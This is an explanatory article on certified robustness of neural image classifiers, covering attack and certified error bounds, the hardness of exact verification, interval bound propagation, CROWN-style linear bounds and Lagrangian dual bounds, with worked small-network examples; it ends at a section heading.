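# Certified test error: computing upper bounds on a classifier's error under norm-bounded perturbations

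## What an upper bound on robust test error is

Certified test error is an upper bound on how often an image classifier could be wrong if someone could alter every test image by up to a small, fixed amount. Ordinary test error counts mistakes on the unaltered images, and it can be very low even for a network that is easy to fool. Researchers have known since 2013 that changes too slight to notice can turn a right answer into a wrong one. An image altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Nobody has a reliable way to compute the exact error under the worst allowed alterations for networks of practical size, so a program computes an upper bound instead. For each test image, it tries to prove that the network classifies the image correctly under every allowed alteration. Every image without such a proof counts as an error, even if no allowed alteration would actually fool the network.

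### Scores, perturbation balls and margins

A classifier takes an image x, as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, computes a score f_i(x) for each class i, and predicts the class with the highest score. Most work on certification deals with networks built from the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Each layer of such a network multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and applies the ReLU to each result separately, except that the last layer skips the ReLU and outputs the scores. A neuron with a positive input is on and outputs that input unchanged, while a neuron with a negative input is off and outputs 0. If the pattern of on and off neurons were fixed, the whole network would be a linear function plus a constant and easy to analyse, but the pattern can differ between an image and its altered versions.

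The alterations need a limit, or the attacker could replace the image with a different one. The usual limit is a perturbation ball, the set of all inputs within distance ε of the given image. In the ℓ∞ norm, the distance is the largest change to any single pixel. In the ℓ2 norm it is ordinary Euclidean distance, and in the ℓ1 norm it is the sum of the absolute changes. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, draws these balls for a two-pixel image, where the ℓ∞ ball is a square, the ℓ2 ball is a circle and the ℓ1 ball is a diamond.

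The value of ε means little without the norm. Images in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Changing every pixel by 0.1 is a perturbation of size 0.1 in ℓ∞, 2.8 in ℓ2 and 78.4 in ℓ1. Some papers also measure brightness from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, so 0.1 becomes about 26.

Whether an attack inside the ball can succeed depends on the margin, the score of the correct class y minus the score of a rival class j:

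m_j(x) = f_y(x) − f_j(x)

If the margin against every rival class stays positive throughout the ball, the network classifies every point in the ball correctly, and the image is robust. Checking this requires finding the minimum of the margin m_j over the ball for each rival j. With ten classes, that makes nine minimisation problems per image, and the image is not robust if any minimum is negative.

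### Robust error and the two figures around it

The definition of the error comes from Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, where it has the name "adversarial error rate":

robust error = (test images with an adversarial example within ε) ÷ (size of the test set)

They define an adversarial example as any perturbed input that the network misclassifies. This includes images the network already gets wrong, with a perturbation of zero. Robust error is therefore never lower than ordinary test error, and it never falls as ε grows.

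Attacking the classifier gives a lower bound on its robust error. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at the image, or at a random point of the ball, and computes the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which a small change increases the loss fastest. It takes a short step in that direction (in an ℓ∞ ball, usually by moving every pixel up or down by the same amount), returns to the nearest point of the ball if the step has left it, and repeats this tens of times, often from several starting points. If it reaches a point with a negative margin, the network is not robust at that image, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that point. Failing to find such a point is only weak evidence that none exists. The margin is not a convex function of the pixels, so the search can stop at a local minimum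 that is not the lowest, and some networks have gradients that are nearly zero or point the wrong way. Dvijotham and colleagues cite 2018 work in which testing against weak attacks led to wrong conclusions about a model's robustness.

Attack error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies anyway or on which a given attack succeeds. Each of these images has an adversarial example, so attack error is a lower bound on robust error. Certified error comes from the other side. It is the share of images that the network misclassifies or for which a verifier, a program that tries to prove or refute robustness, has produced no certificate. Provided the verifier never certifies an image that can be attacked, every image with an adversarial example lands in this group, together with some robust images that the verifier could not handle. Hence

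attack error ≤ robust error ≤ certified error

A certificate proves only that the predicted class stays the same throughout the ball. A misclassified image therefore still counts as an error, even if its prediction is certified.

Suppose a test set of 1,000 images gives the following result.

| Outcome | Images | In attack error | In certified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified without any change | 40 | yes | yes |
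| Successfully attacked | 180 | yes | yes |
| Certified | 700 | no | no |
| Undecided | 80 | no | yes |
| Total counted as errors | | 220 (22%) | 300 (30%) |

Ordinary test error is 4%, and robust error is between 22% and 30%. The gap between these bounds comes from the 80 images on which the attack failed and the verifier either ran out of time or computed too loose a bound. A better attack could raise the lower bound and a better verifier could reduce the upper bound, but the network and its robust error would stay the same.

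*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) gives an example of how much the choice of verifier can matter. It reports accuracies, which are 100% minus the corresponding errors. For one MNIST network, the upper bound on robust accuracy was 48%, and a computationally heavy verifier certified 22% of the images by itself. When a lighter verifier ran first and the heavy one received only the remaining images, the certified share rose to 36%, because the heavy verifier had failed to converge on some images that the lighter one could certify. In terms of error, the network's robust error is at least 52%, and its certified error fell from 78% to 64% without any change to its weights. Certified error therefore depends on both the network and the verifier, and a high value may be due to either.

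### Why the exact figure is hard to get

Deciding whether a given ball contains an adversarial example is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. Every known algorithm for them takes exponential time in the worst case. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) distinguish questions about whether some input has a property, which are NP-complete for ReLU networks, from questions about whether all inputs do, which are coNP-complete. Robustness is a question of the second kind. An adversarial example is a short proof that an image is not robust, but complexity theorists do not expect every robust image to have a short proof of its robustness.

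Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, give a careful proof of NP-completeness after finding gaps in the original proof, from the 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex. To show membership in NP, one guesses whether each ReLU is on or off. The network is then linear, and if linear inequalities describe the ball, as they do for ℓ∞ and ℓ1, finding an adversarial example with that on/off pattern is a linear programme, solvable in polynomial time. The problem is hard because k neurons can have up to 2^k patterns.

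Their hardness proof turns a standard logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a network. The puzzle asks whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of clauses, each of the form "this or that or the other". Give the network one input x_i between 0 and 1 per variable, and build an output out of two parts:

- For each variable, add ReLU(½ − x_i) + ReLU(x_i − ½). This equals the distance of x_i from ½, so it reaches its maximum of ½ only when x_i is exactly 0 or 1.
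- For each clause, subtract ReLU(1 − s), where s adds up x_i for each variable in the clause and 1 − x_i for each negated one. At inputs of 0 and 1 this penalty vanishes exactly when the clause is true.

The output is at most n/2, and it equals n/2 only at an input that encodes a satisfying assignment. The allowed inputs form an ℓ∞ ball of radius ½ around a uniformly grey image. If we define the margin as n/2 minus the output, the margin falls to zero somewhere in that ball if and only if the puzzle has a solution. A program that could always decide quickly whether a classifier is robust (counting a tie as a success for the attacker) could therefore also solve 3SAT quickly.

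This network has a single hidden layer, so verification is hard even for shallow networks. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that it is NP-complete even for feedforward ReLU networks only four neurons wide, if they may be deep. Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. Dvijotham and colleagues prove hardness for networks that use the smooth sigmoid function instead of the ReLU.

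A guaranteed approximation is also hard to compute. Li and colleagues report a result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier is guaranteed to certify even a constant fraction of the true safe distance on every network. These are worst-case results, and a particular trained network may be much easier to verify. Still, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) report in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that Reluplex, an early verifier, could need several hours for a single input to a network of 300 neurons.

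Verifiers handle this in different ways, and they can be classified by whether they are sound and whether they are complete. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) defines a verifier as sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "holds", and as complete if it never returns "unknown" and its "violated" is always true. Given enough time, a complete verifier settles every image. An incomplete one usually replaces the set of outputs that the network can produce with a larger and simpler set. If the larger set contains no wrong answer, the image is robust. If it does contain one, the network may still be unable to produce that answer, so "violated" from such a verifier means only "not proved".

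Certified error needs only a sound verifier to be a valid upper bound, though some methods weaken soundness slightly by using certificates that hold with high probability. Completeness affects how tight the bound is. With unlimited time, a sound and complete verifier would make certified error equal to robust error. Attack error, which is a lower bound, would also equal robust error if the attack never missed an adversarial example.

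### A yes or no, or a radius

Some verifiers take ε as given and return yes or no. Others return a certified radius for the image, the largest ε at which their method can still prove it robust. Zhang and colleagues compute such a radius. Ideally it would equal the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which they call the minimum adversarial distortion, but their method guarantees only that the radius does not exceed that distance. A yes-or-no verifier can also produce a radius through bisection on ε, which requires running it repeatedly.

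Radii give more information, because a proof for one ball covers every smaller ball around the same image. Given a radius for each correctly classified image, certified error at any ε is the share of images that are misclassified or have a radius below ε. Suppose one of five images is misclassified and the others have radii 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09. Certified error is 20% at ε = 0.01, 60% at ε = 0.03 and 80% at ε = 0.06. One pass over the test set gives the whole curve of certified error against ε. Attacks can give a matching curve of lower bounds if the smallest successful perturbation is recorded for each image.

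An average radius can't replace the list of radii. Zhang and colleagues report radii up to 26% larger than those of an earlier method, but certified error at a chosen ε changes only if some image's radius crosses that ε, so the 26% figure doesn't determine whether the error changes.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

The methods for computing certificates are easier to compare on an example with a known answer. Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, which is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around the point (0, 0). There are two hidden neurons and a single rival class:

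h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

margin = 2.5 − h1 − h2

At the centre both neurons output 0 and the margin is 2.5. To find the worst margin in the ball, go through the on/off patterns:

- Both on: h1 + h2 = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which is at most 2.
- Only h1 on: the sum is x1 + x2, at most 2.
- Only h2 on: the sum is x1 − x2, again at most 2.
- Both off: the sum is 0.

So the maximum of h1 + h2 is 2, reached for example at (1, 0), where both neurons output 1. The true worst margin is therefore 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, and the input is robust.

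The true safe distance is 1.25. The hidden neurons have no bias terms, so in a ball of radius ε the largest possible sum is 2ε and the worst margin is 2.5 − 2ε. This margin is positive only when ε is below 1.25, so no sound verifier can certify a larger radius.

Four patterns are easy to check, but a network with 300 neurons could have 2^300. A faster method has to avoid enumerating them, and in this example it could go wrong by treating the hidden neurons separately. Each neuron can reach 2, h1 at the corner (1, 1) and h2 at the corner (1, −1), but when one is 2, the other is 0.

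## Bounding the output with intervals and linear functions

Treating the hidden neurons separately gives a valid but loose bound and takes very little computation. Interval bound propagation does this at every layer. CROWN and related methods use more computation to keep some of the dependence between neurons, so they can usually certify larger balls.

### Intervals

Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper limit. To apply it to a network, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe the range of each input by its centre μ and its radius r. In an ℓ∞ ball, the centres are the pixel values of the image and every radius is ε. A layer with weight matrix W and constants b turns these into

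centre = Wμ + b

radius = |W|r

where |W| is W without its minus signs. The signs drop out because an output is highest when every input with a positive weight is at the top of its range and every input with a negative weight is at the bottom. Centre minus radius and centre plus radius are the neuron's pre-activation bounds, l and u, which limit its input over the whole ball. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its output lies between ReLU(l) and ReLU(u), and these two numbers give the centre and radius for the next layer.

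Pre-activation bounds also show which neurons are sure to stay on or off throughout the ball. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always on, and if u is at most 0, it is always off. Its output is linear in its pre-activation in both cases. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable, meaning that it may be on at some points of the ball and off at others.

The whole computation takes about as much work as running the network twice, since each layer needs one product with W and one with |W|. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) gives an equivalent formula that handles positive and negative weights separately and takes as much work as four runs.

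In the small network, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both have centre 0 and radius 2, so both hidden neurons have pre-activations between −2 and 2 and outputs between 0 and 2. The lower bound on the margin is therefore 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. The true worst margin is 0.5, so the input is robust, but the intervals fail to certify it because they include the impossible case where h1 and h2 are both 2.

The interval bound would be just as loose without the ReLUs. The margin would then be 2.5 − 2·x1, its true minimum would still be 0.5, and the intervals would still give −1.5. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) analyses this loss for networks that consist only of weight matrices. The exact output range is found by multiplying the matrices and then taking absolute values, whereas interval propagation takes the absolute values first. In the example, the product of the two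 layers is (−2, 0), because the two contributions of x2 cancel, and the output radius is 2. If the absolute values are taken first, the product is (2, 2) and the radius is 4. The same kind of loss can occur at every further layer, and the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that the intervals tend to widen as networks get deeper.

Some of the looseness is easy to avoid in the last layer. Suppose the correct class has score h and a rival has score h − 1, where h is a hidden neuron with outputs between 0 and 2. The margin is always 1, but bounding the two scores separately allows a correct score of 0 and a rival score of 1, which gives a margin of −1. Gowal and colleagues therefore subtract the rival's weights from those of the correct class before computing any bounds, and use intervals only up to the last hidden layer. The margin of the small network is already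 written this way.

Interval bounds are usually too loose to be useful for a network trained in the ordinary way, but training a network to suit them can make them much tighter (see "How close certified error comes to attack error, and at what cost").

### Linear bounds and the backward pass

The contributions of x2 can cancel only if x2 is still a variable in the calculation when they are added. Linear methods therefore write the output as a function of the pixels and substitute the limits of the ball only at the end. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) did this for ReLU networks with an algorithm called Fast-Lin. CROWN, by Zhang and colleagues, generalises Fast-Lin.

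The obstacle is the unstable neurons, which aren't linear. CROWN encloses each of them between two straight lines. For a neuron with input y between l and u, these are

upper line: (y − l) · u/(u − l)

lower line: a·y, for some a between 0 and 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, from 0 at y = l to u at y = u. The graph bends upwards, so it never rises above that line. The lower line passes through the corner of the graph at 0. Allowing every output between the lines, instead of only the true one, is called a relaxation. It makes the problem easier but the bound looser. Stable neurons are already linear, so they need no relaxation.

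With lines for all neurons, the algorithm works backwards from the margin. In terms of the last hidden layer, the margin is a constant plus a sum of terms w·ReLU(y). A lower bound on the margin needs a lower bound on each term. If w is positive, the term is small when the ReLU is small, so the algorithm substitutes the lower line. If w is negative, it substitutes the upper line. The result is linear in the inputs y of that layer. Each y is in turn a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer before, so the algorithm multiplies by the weights, collects the coefficients, and again chooses a line for each neuron by the sign of its new coefficient. After the first layer only pixels remain:

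margin ≥ A·x + c for every x in the ball

In the small network both hidden neurons have coefficient −1, so both need their upper line, which is ½y + 1 for bounds of −2 and 2:

h1 + h2 ≤ ½(x1 + x2) + 1 + ½(x1 − x2) + 1 = x1 + 2

margin ≥ 0.5 − x1

This time x2 does cancel.

A linear function is easy to minimise over a ball. If x0 is the image and p the norm of the ball, the minimum is

A·x0 + c − ε‖A‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

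The norm ‖·‖_q is the dual of the norm that defines the ball. For an ℓ∞ ball it is the sum of the absolute coefficients of A, since the attacker can move every pixel by ε in the harmful direction. For an ℓ2 ball it is the Euclidean length of A. For an ℓ1 ball it is the largest absolute coefficient, because the attacker does the most harm by putting the whole perturbation on one pixel. In the example, x0 is (0, 0), A is (−1, 0) and c is 0.5, so the worst margin is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. This is better than the −1.5 from intervals, but it is not a certificate because it is still negative.

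Changing the norm can change whether a bound certifies the input. In the ℓ2 ball of radius 1, both hidden inputs lie between −√2 and √2. The upper lines are ½(y + √2), so the margin is at least 2.5 − √2 − x1. Since x1 is at most 1, this is at least about 0.09, and the linear bound certifies the input. Intervals that start from the same hidden ranges give a lower bound of 2.5 − 2√2, or about −0.33, and do not certify it.

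The lines depend on the pre-activation bounds l and u, so the algorithm must compute these before it can bound the margin. The dual-norm formula gives them exactly for the first hidden layer. For a neuron in a later layer, the algorithm treats the pre-activation as the output of a shorter network and runs the same backward pass on it, once for the lower bound and once for the upper. It does this layer by layer until it reaches the margin.

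These bounds are computed for one value of ε. A larger ball widens the pre-activation bounds, which tilts the lines and changes A and c, so the largest ε that works has no simple formula. Zhang and colleagues find it by binary search. They compute all the bounds at some ε, increase ε if the margin is positive, decrease it if not, and stop when the steps are small enough. Every ε that passes the check has its own proof, so the search can't produce a false certificate. The image's certified radius is the smallest of the radii found against its rival classes.

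The small network is simple enough to do without the search:

| Method | Worst margin in the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε | At ε = 1 | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2.5 − 4ε | −1.5 | 0.625 |
| Linear bounds | 2.5 − 3ε | −0.5 | 0.833 |
| Exact | 2.5 − 2ε | 0.5 | 1.25 |

### Choosing the lower slope

Fast-Lin uses the same slope, u/(u − l), for both lines of a neuron, so the upper and lower bounds on any output share the same coefficients and one pass computes both. CROWN keeps the upper line but allows the lower line a different slope a, chosen to minimize the area between the lower line and the ReLU.

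Suppose a neuron's input ranges over [l, u] = [−1, 3], and a line through the origin with slope a, between 0 and 1, bounds the ReLU from below. The area between the ReLU and the line is a/2 to the left of 0 and 4.5(1 − a) to the right. Fast-Lin's slope of 0.75 gives a total area of 0.375 + 1.125 = 1.5, while slope 1 gives 0.5 and slope 0 gives 4.5. The total is linear in a, so its minimum is always at 0 or 1, and comparing the two gives CROWN's rule: slope 1 if u is at least |l|, otherwise slope 0.

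The area is only a proxy for the goal, a high lower bound on the margin. Suppose the margin were ReLU(y), with y in [−1, 3]. Its true minimum is 0. A lower line of slope 0 gives exactly 0, while slope 1, which has the smallest area, gives −1. If the margin were ReLU(y) − y, the true minimum would still be 0, but slope 1 would be exact and slope 0 would give −3. The best slope depends on the rest of the network, and later verifiers optimise it for each neuron instead of fixing it by a rule (α-CROWN, in "The limit of neuron-by-neuron relaxations, and tighter ones").

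A poor slope can even make linear bounds worse than intervals. Add a neuron to the small network with input h1 + h2 − 1, and compute its pre-activation bounds at ε = 1:

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 | 3 |
| Fast-Lin | −2 | 2 |
| CROWN | −3 | 2 |
| Better of intervals and CROWN | −1 | 2 |
| True range | −1 | 1 |

The upper bound improves, again because x2 cancels. The lower bound gets worse because CROWN replaces h1 and h2 with the linear functions x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, whose sum can fall to −2 although neither neuron can go below 0. Slopes 0 and 1 give relaxations of equal area for these neurons, and the rule breaks the tie by choosing slope 1, which gives the worse bound here.

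Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, deals with this by computing both kinds of bounds and keeping the tighter lower limit and the tighter upper limit for each neuron. Both kinds are valid, so the combination is too, and the extra computation never makes the result worse. In Tang's algorithm, a setting for each layer controls how many layers back the linear bounds go. Setting it to zero everywhere gives interval propagation, and going back to the input from every layer gives Fast-Lin or CROWN. The hybrid CROWN-IBP uses intervals for all the hidden layers and a single backward pass for the margin, which saves most of the computation.

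Researchers in program analysis developed a method much like CROWN. DeepPoly, which Gagandeep Singh and colleagues at ETH Zurich published in 2019, comes from abstract interpretation, a technique for proving things about a program by running it on whole sets of inputs at once. DeepPoly stores two linear bounds and two numerical limits for every neuron and substitutes backwards to the input to tighten the limits. Like CROWN, it gives a ReLU's lower bound a slope of 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the upper and lower bounds. The two methods therefore give essentially the same bounds on a ReLU network, and papers often use their names interchangeably.

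### Other activation functions

The backward pass also works with activation functions other than the ReLU, as long as one line bounds the function from above and another bounds it from below between l and u. Zhang and colleagues give such lines for tanh, the sigmoid and arctan. All three are S-shaped, curving upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones.

If l and u are both positive, the curve bends downwards over the whole range, so any tangent lies above it and the chord between its end points lies below it. If both are negative, the chord is the upper line and a tangent is the lower one. If the range includes 0, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches it again at a point d to the right of 0. The lower line starts at the right end and touches the curve to the left of 0. There is no formula for d, so the algorithm finds it by binary search. If d lies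 beyond the end of the range, the algorithm uses the chord instead.

For tanh on [−1, 1], the upper line starts at the point (−1, −0.76), has slope 0.82 and touches the curve near 0.46. At y = 1 the line's height is 0.87, while tanh is 0.76. The lower line is its mirror image. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, such activations took only about 20% more time than ReLUs.

The paper also describes a variant that replaces some of the lines with parabolas. A parabola can follow a ReLU more closely, but after substitution the bound is a quadratic function of the previous layer, which is hard to minimise in general. The authors keep the problem convex by using parabolas only for lower bounds on the activations and straight lines for upper bounds, and they solve it with projected gradient descent. Every local minimum of a convex function is a global minimum, so the descent can't get stuck at a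 worse one, as it can when used as an attack. If the solver stops before converging, its value lies above the true minimum and isn't a valid lower bound. The authors report that a few iterations are usually enough, and they use the linear version for deeper networks.

### Cost and measured radii

For a network with m layers of n neurons, CROWN takes O(m²n³) operations, most of them to compute the pre-activation bounds. A backward pass from layer k carries a row of coefficients for each of the layer's n neurons and multiplies all the rows by an n × n matrix at every earlier layer. Each multiplication takes about n³ operations, so the pass takes about kn³, and the passes from all layers together take on the order of m²n³. Interval propagation multiplies matrices by single vectors, which takes on the order of mn² operations in total. This is fewer than CROWN by a factor on the order of mn, which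 is about 7,000 for seven layers of 1,024 neurons.

Weng and colleagues found that Fast-Lin was more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex, an exact solver, on networks small enough for both, but its radii were two to three times smaller than the exact distances. It was 33 to 14,000 times faster than methods that solve a linear programme for the neurons, and its radii were usually within about 10% of theirs.

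Zhang and colleagues compared Fast-Lin and CROWN on networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. They took 100 random test images, left out the misclassified ones, chose a random rival class for each image, and computed the certified radius against that class alone. The table shows some of their mean radii in the ℓ∞ norm, the mean time per image on one processor core, and the mean size of the perturbations an attack used to reach the same rival class.

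| Network | Fast-Lin | CROWN | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.03083 (0.18 s) | 0.03353 (0.17 s) | 0.1291 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.00823 (1.53 s) | 0.00997 (3.57 s) | 0.1303 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.00170 (19.6 s) | 0.00212 (36.7 s) | 0.0235 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.00134 (8.98 s) | 0.00169 (16.66 s) | 0.0218 |

CROWN's advantage grows from 9% on the shallowest network to 26% on the deepest. It takes about twice as long on the larger networks, probably because its upper and lower bounds no longer share coefficients.

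The gap between CROWN and the attack is much larger than the gap between CROWN and Fast-Lin. On MNIST, going from two layers to four hardly changed the size of the successful attacks, but the certified radius fell by more than two thirds. The deeper network is probably about as robust as the shallow one, and the bound has become looser. Exact answers, where available, are also close to the attack. In *CNN-Cert*, Boopathy, Weng and colleagues (2019) ran Reluplex on a two-layer MNIST network with 20 neurons per layer and found that the nearest adversarial example was 0.083 away on average. The attack found examples at 0.087, while the best of their linear bounds certified 0.037. That comparison used only ten images and a tiny network, so it can't show how much of the gap on large networks comes from loose bounds and how much from weak attacks.

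Zhang and colleagues don't state how they scaled the pixels. If black and white are one unit apart, as is usual, CROWN's mean radius of 0.00169 is 0.43 of a grey level on the 0–255 scale of an ordinary image file. Fast-Lin's radius is 0.34 of a level, and the mean attack is 5.6 levels. Such a file stores only whole levels, so the smallest possible change to a pixel is 1 level. For an image with the mean radius, CROWN therefore proves that the random rival class can't win within a ball that contains no other image the file could store.

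### Convolutional networks and arbitrary graphs

Most image classifiers are convolutional, meaning that they compute each neuron from a small patch of the previous layer and use the same weights at every position. A convolution is linear, so CROWN can handle it when it is written out as an ordinary weight matrix, but that matrix is huge and mostly zeros. Boopathy and colleagues instead keep the coefficients of the bounds in the form of a convolution throughout the backward pass.

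For m layers with n filters of k × k weights each and an input of r × r pixels, they give the running time as O(r²m⁶k⁴n³), against O(r⁶m²n³) for the written-out matrices. The ratio of the two is (mk/r)⁴, so the saving is large for shallow networks and shrinks with depth, since the patch of pixels that influences a neuron grows with every layer until it covers the image. With 3 × 3 filters on 32 × 32 images, the formula gives no saving beyond about ten layers. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, they measured a speed-up of about five times over Fast-Lin in the ℓ∞ norm.

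They also derive bounds for the other common components. After training, batch normalisation only scales and shifts its input, so it needs no relaxation. A residual block adds its input to its output, which adds 1 to the matching coefficients. Max pooling passes on the largest value in a patch and needs a pair of linear bounds. These bounds seem to reduce the certified radius. A version of LeNet, a small classic network for digits, had a mean certified ℓ∞ radius of 0.0120 with max pooling and 0.0273 without it. Attacks on the version with pooling needed larger perturbations, 0.17 against 0.12, so the lower radius probably comes from the relaxation of the pooling step and not from a weaker network.

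The largest test in the 2019 paper used a seven-layer network on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of a large photograph collection. The computation took about an hour and a half per image. The mean certified ℓ∞ radius was 0.0003, and the mean radius found by the attack was 0.48.

The software library auto_LiRPA removes the need to derive bounds for each architecture. It accepts any computation graph, meaning any loop-free calculation made of elementary steps such as additions, multiplications and ReLUs. Once each kind of step has its own pair of linear bounds, the backward pass works on any combination of steps. The network's weights are also inputs to the graph, so the library can bound the effect of changing them instead of the pixels.

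These bounds are still the core of alpha-beta-CROWN, a leading verifier in 2026. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong et al., 2026) describes how the program computes a linear lower bound over a box of inputs and, if the bound is inconclusive, splits the box into smaller ones and tries again. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. The box can have separate limits for each input, so a user can also exclude the parts of an ℓ∞ ball where a pixel would be darker than black or brighter than white.

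### From mean radii to a certified error

None of the mean radii above is a certified test error. They are averages, and the experiments left out misclassified images and tested only one rival class per image instead of all nine. Zhang and colleagues also report radii against the runner-up, the class with the second-highest score, which give a mean of 0.00148 instead of 0.00169 for the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. An image's certified radius is the smallest over all nine rivals, so the mean certified radius can't exceed 0.00148.

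To compute a certified error at a given norm and ε, the verifier has to bound the margin between the true class and each of the nine other classes for every correctly classified test image. Gowal and colleagues do this for MNIST and CIFAR-10, reporting results on all 10,000 test images of each.

With CROWN, checking an image against all nine rival classes at one ε takes less computation than finding nine separate radii. The pre-activation bounds don't depend on the rival class, so only the last backward pass needs nine rows of coefficients instead of one, and a single ε requires no binary search. At 16.66 seconds per image, searching for one radius on each of 10,000 images would take about 46 hours on one core, and checking them at one ε should take a fraction of that.

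The published mean radii do allow a rough estimate of certified error. Because radii can't be negative, the share of images with a radius of at least ε is at most the mean radius divided by ε. For example, at most a tenth of the images can have radii of at least ten times the mean, since a larger share would make the mean higher than it is. A common choice for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255, or 0.0314. With a mean of at most 0.00148, CROWN could certify at most 4.7% of the correctly classified images in the sample, for a certified error of at least 95%, compared with 90% for always guessing the same class.

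Much of the 95% error bound is due to the network itself. Attacks towards the runner-up class had a mean size of 0.0102, so by the same argument at most 33% of these images can be robust at 8/255. The robust error on these images is therefore at least 67%, and the remaining gap to 95% could be due to either the network or the looseness of the bounds.

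## Bounding the output with a Lagrangian dual

CROWN chooses its lines by a rule and computes one bound. If that bound is too loose to certify an image, extra computing time doesn't help. Dvijotham and colleagues instead optimise the bound. They attach an adjustable number, a Lagrange multiplier, to each equation of the network. Every setting of the multipliers gives a valid bound, and searching over the settings can tighten the bound for as long as time allows.

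### Verification as a maximisation problem

The method starts from a specification, a linear inequality that the network's outputs f(x) must satisfy for every allowed input:

c·f(x) + d ≤ 0 for every x in the ball

The left-hand side is the violation. For robustness against a rival class j, the violation is f_j(x) − f_y(x), which is the margin with its sign reversed. An upper bound below zero therefore certifies the image against that rival.

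The same form covers other requirements, such as the paper's example of a network whose output must never fall when an input rises. The set of allowed inputs can also be something other than a norm ball, as long as a linear function can be maximised over it efficiently. One such set contains all images that differ from the original in at most k pixels, each by at most ε. The maximum of a linear function over this set is the function's value at the original image plus ε times the sum of its k largest absolute coefficients.

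For the small network from the earlier sections, write z1 and z2 for the inputs of the two hidden neurons. The problem is then:

maximise ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) − 2.5

subject to z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2

Here x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, so z1 and z2 lie between −2 and 2. The true maximum is −0.5, the negative of the worst margin.

### Attaching multipliers to the equations

The two equations make the problem hard, because they tie z1 and z2 to the same pair of inputs. Lagrangian relaxation drops the equations and instead adds each equation's mismatch, times a multiplier, to the objective (μ now stands for a multiplier, not for the centre of an interval):

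ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) − 2.5 + μ1(z1 − x1 − x2) + μ2(z2 − x1 + x2)

With the multipliers held fixed, no term contains more than one of the variables z1, z2, x1 and x2. Collecting the terms gives three separate problems and a constant:

- maximise ReLU(z1) + μ1·z1 for z1 between −2 and 2
- maximise ReLU(z2) + μ2·z2 for z2 between −2 and 2
- maximise −(μ1 + μ2)·x1 − (μ1 − μ2)·x2 over the ball

Each neuron's problem has a single variable, and its objective is linear on each side of 0, so the maximum is at −2, 0 or 2. The problem over the ball is linear, and its maximum is |μ1 + μ2| + |μ1 − μ2|. Adding the three maxima and subtracting 2.5 gives the bound.

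| μ1 = μ2 | Maximum for each neuron | Maximum over the ball | Bound on the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| −0.25 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| −0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Setting the multipliers to zero removes the mismatch term and gives the interval bound, a margin of at least −1.5. The best multipliers, −0.5 each, give a margin of at least −0.5, the same as CROWN's linear bound. The input is robust, but even the best multipliers do not certify it. At the optimum, both neurons can still reach their maxima at z = 2, whereas the true worst input (1, 0) gives each of them only z = 1.

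A deeper network needs a second set of multipliers. Each layer has a linear equation z = Wx + b, with multipliers μ, and an activation equation x′ = φ(z), with multipliers λ, where φ is the activation function and x′ is the input of the next layer. The relaxed problem then separates into three kinds of pieces:

- For each neuron's pre-activation, maximise μz − λφ(z) between its bounds l and u. In the last hidden layer, −λ is the neuron's weight in the violation.
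- For each neuron's output, maximise a linear function whose coefficient is the matching entry of λ − Wᵀμ, with μ and W taken from the next linear step. The maximum is at the upper limit of the output if the coefficient is positive and at the lower limit otherwise.
- For the pixels, maximise −(Wᵀμ)·x over the ball. The maximum is −(Wᵀμ)·x0 + ε‖Wᵀμ‖_q, where x0 is the image and ‖·‖_q is the dual norm from the previous section.

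The remaining terms, −b·μ for each layer, are constants. Evaluating the bound takes about one multiplication by each weight matrix, much like a single pass through the network.

### Why any multipliers will do

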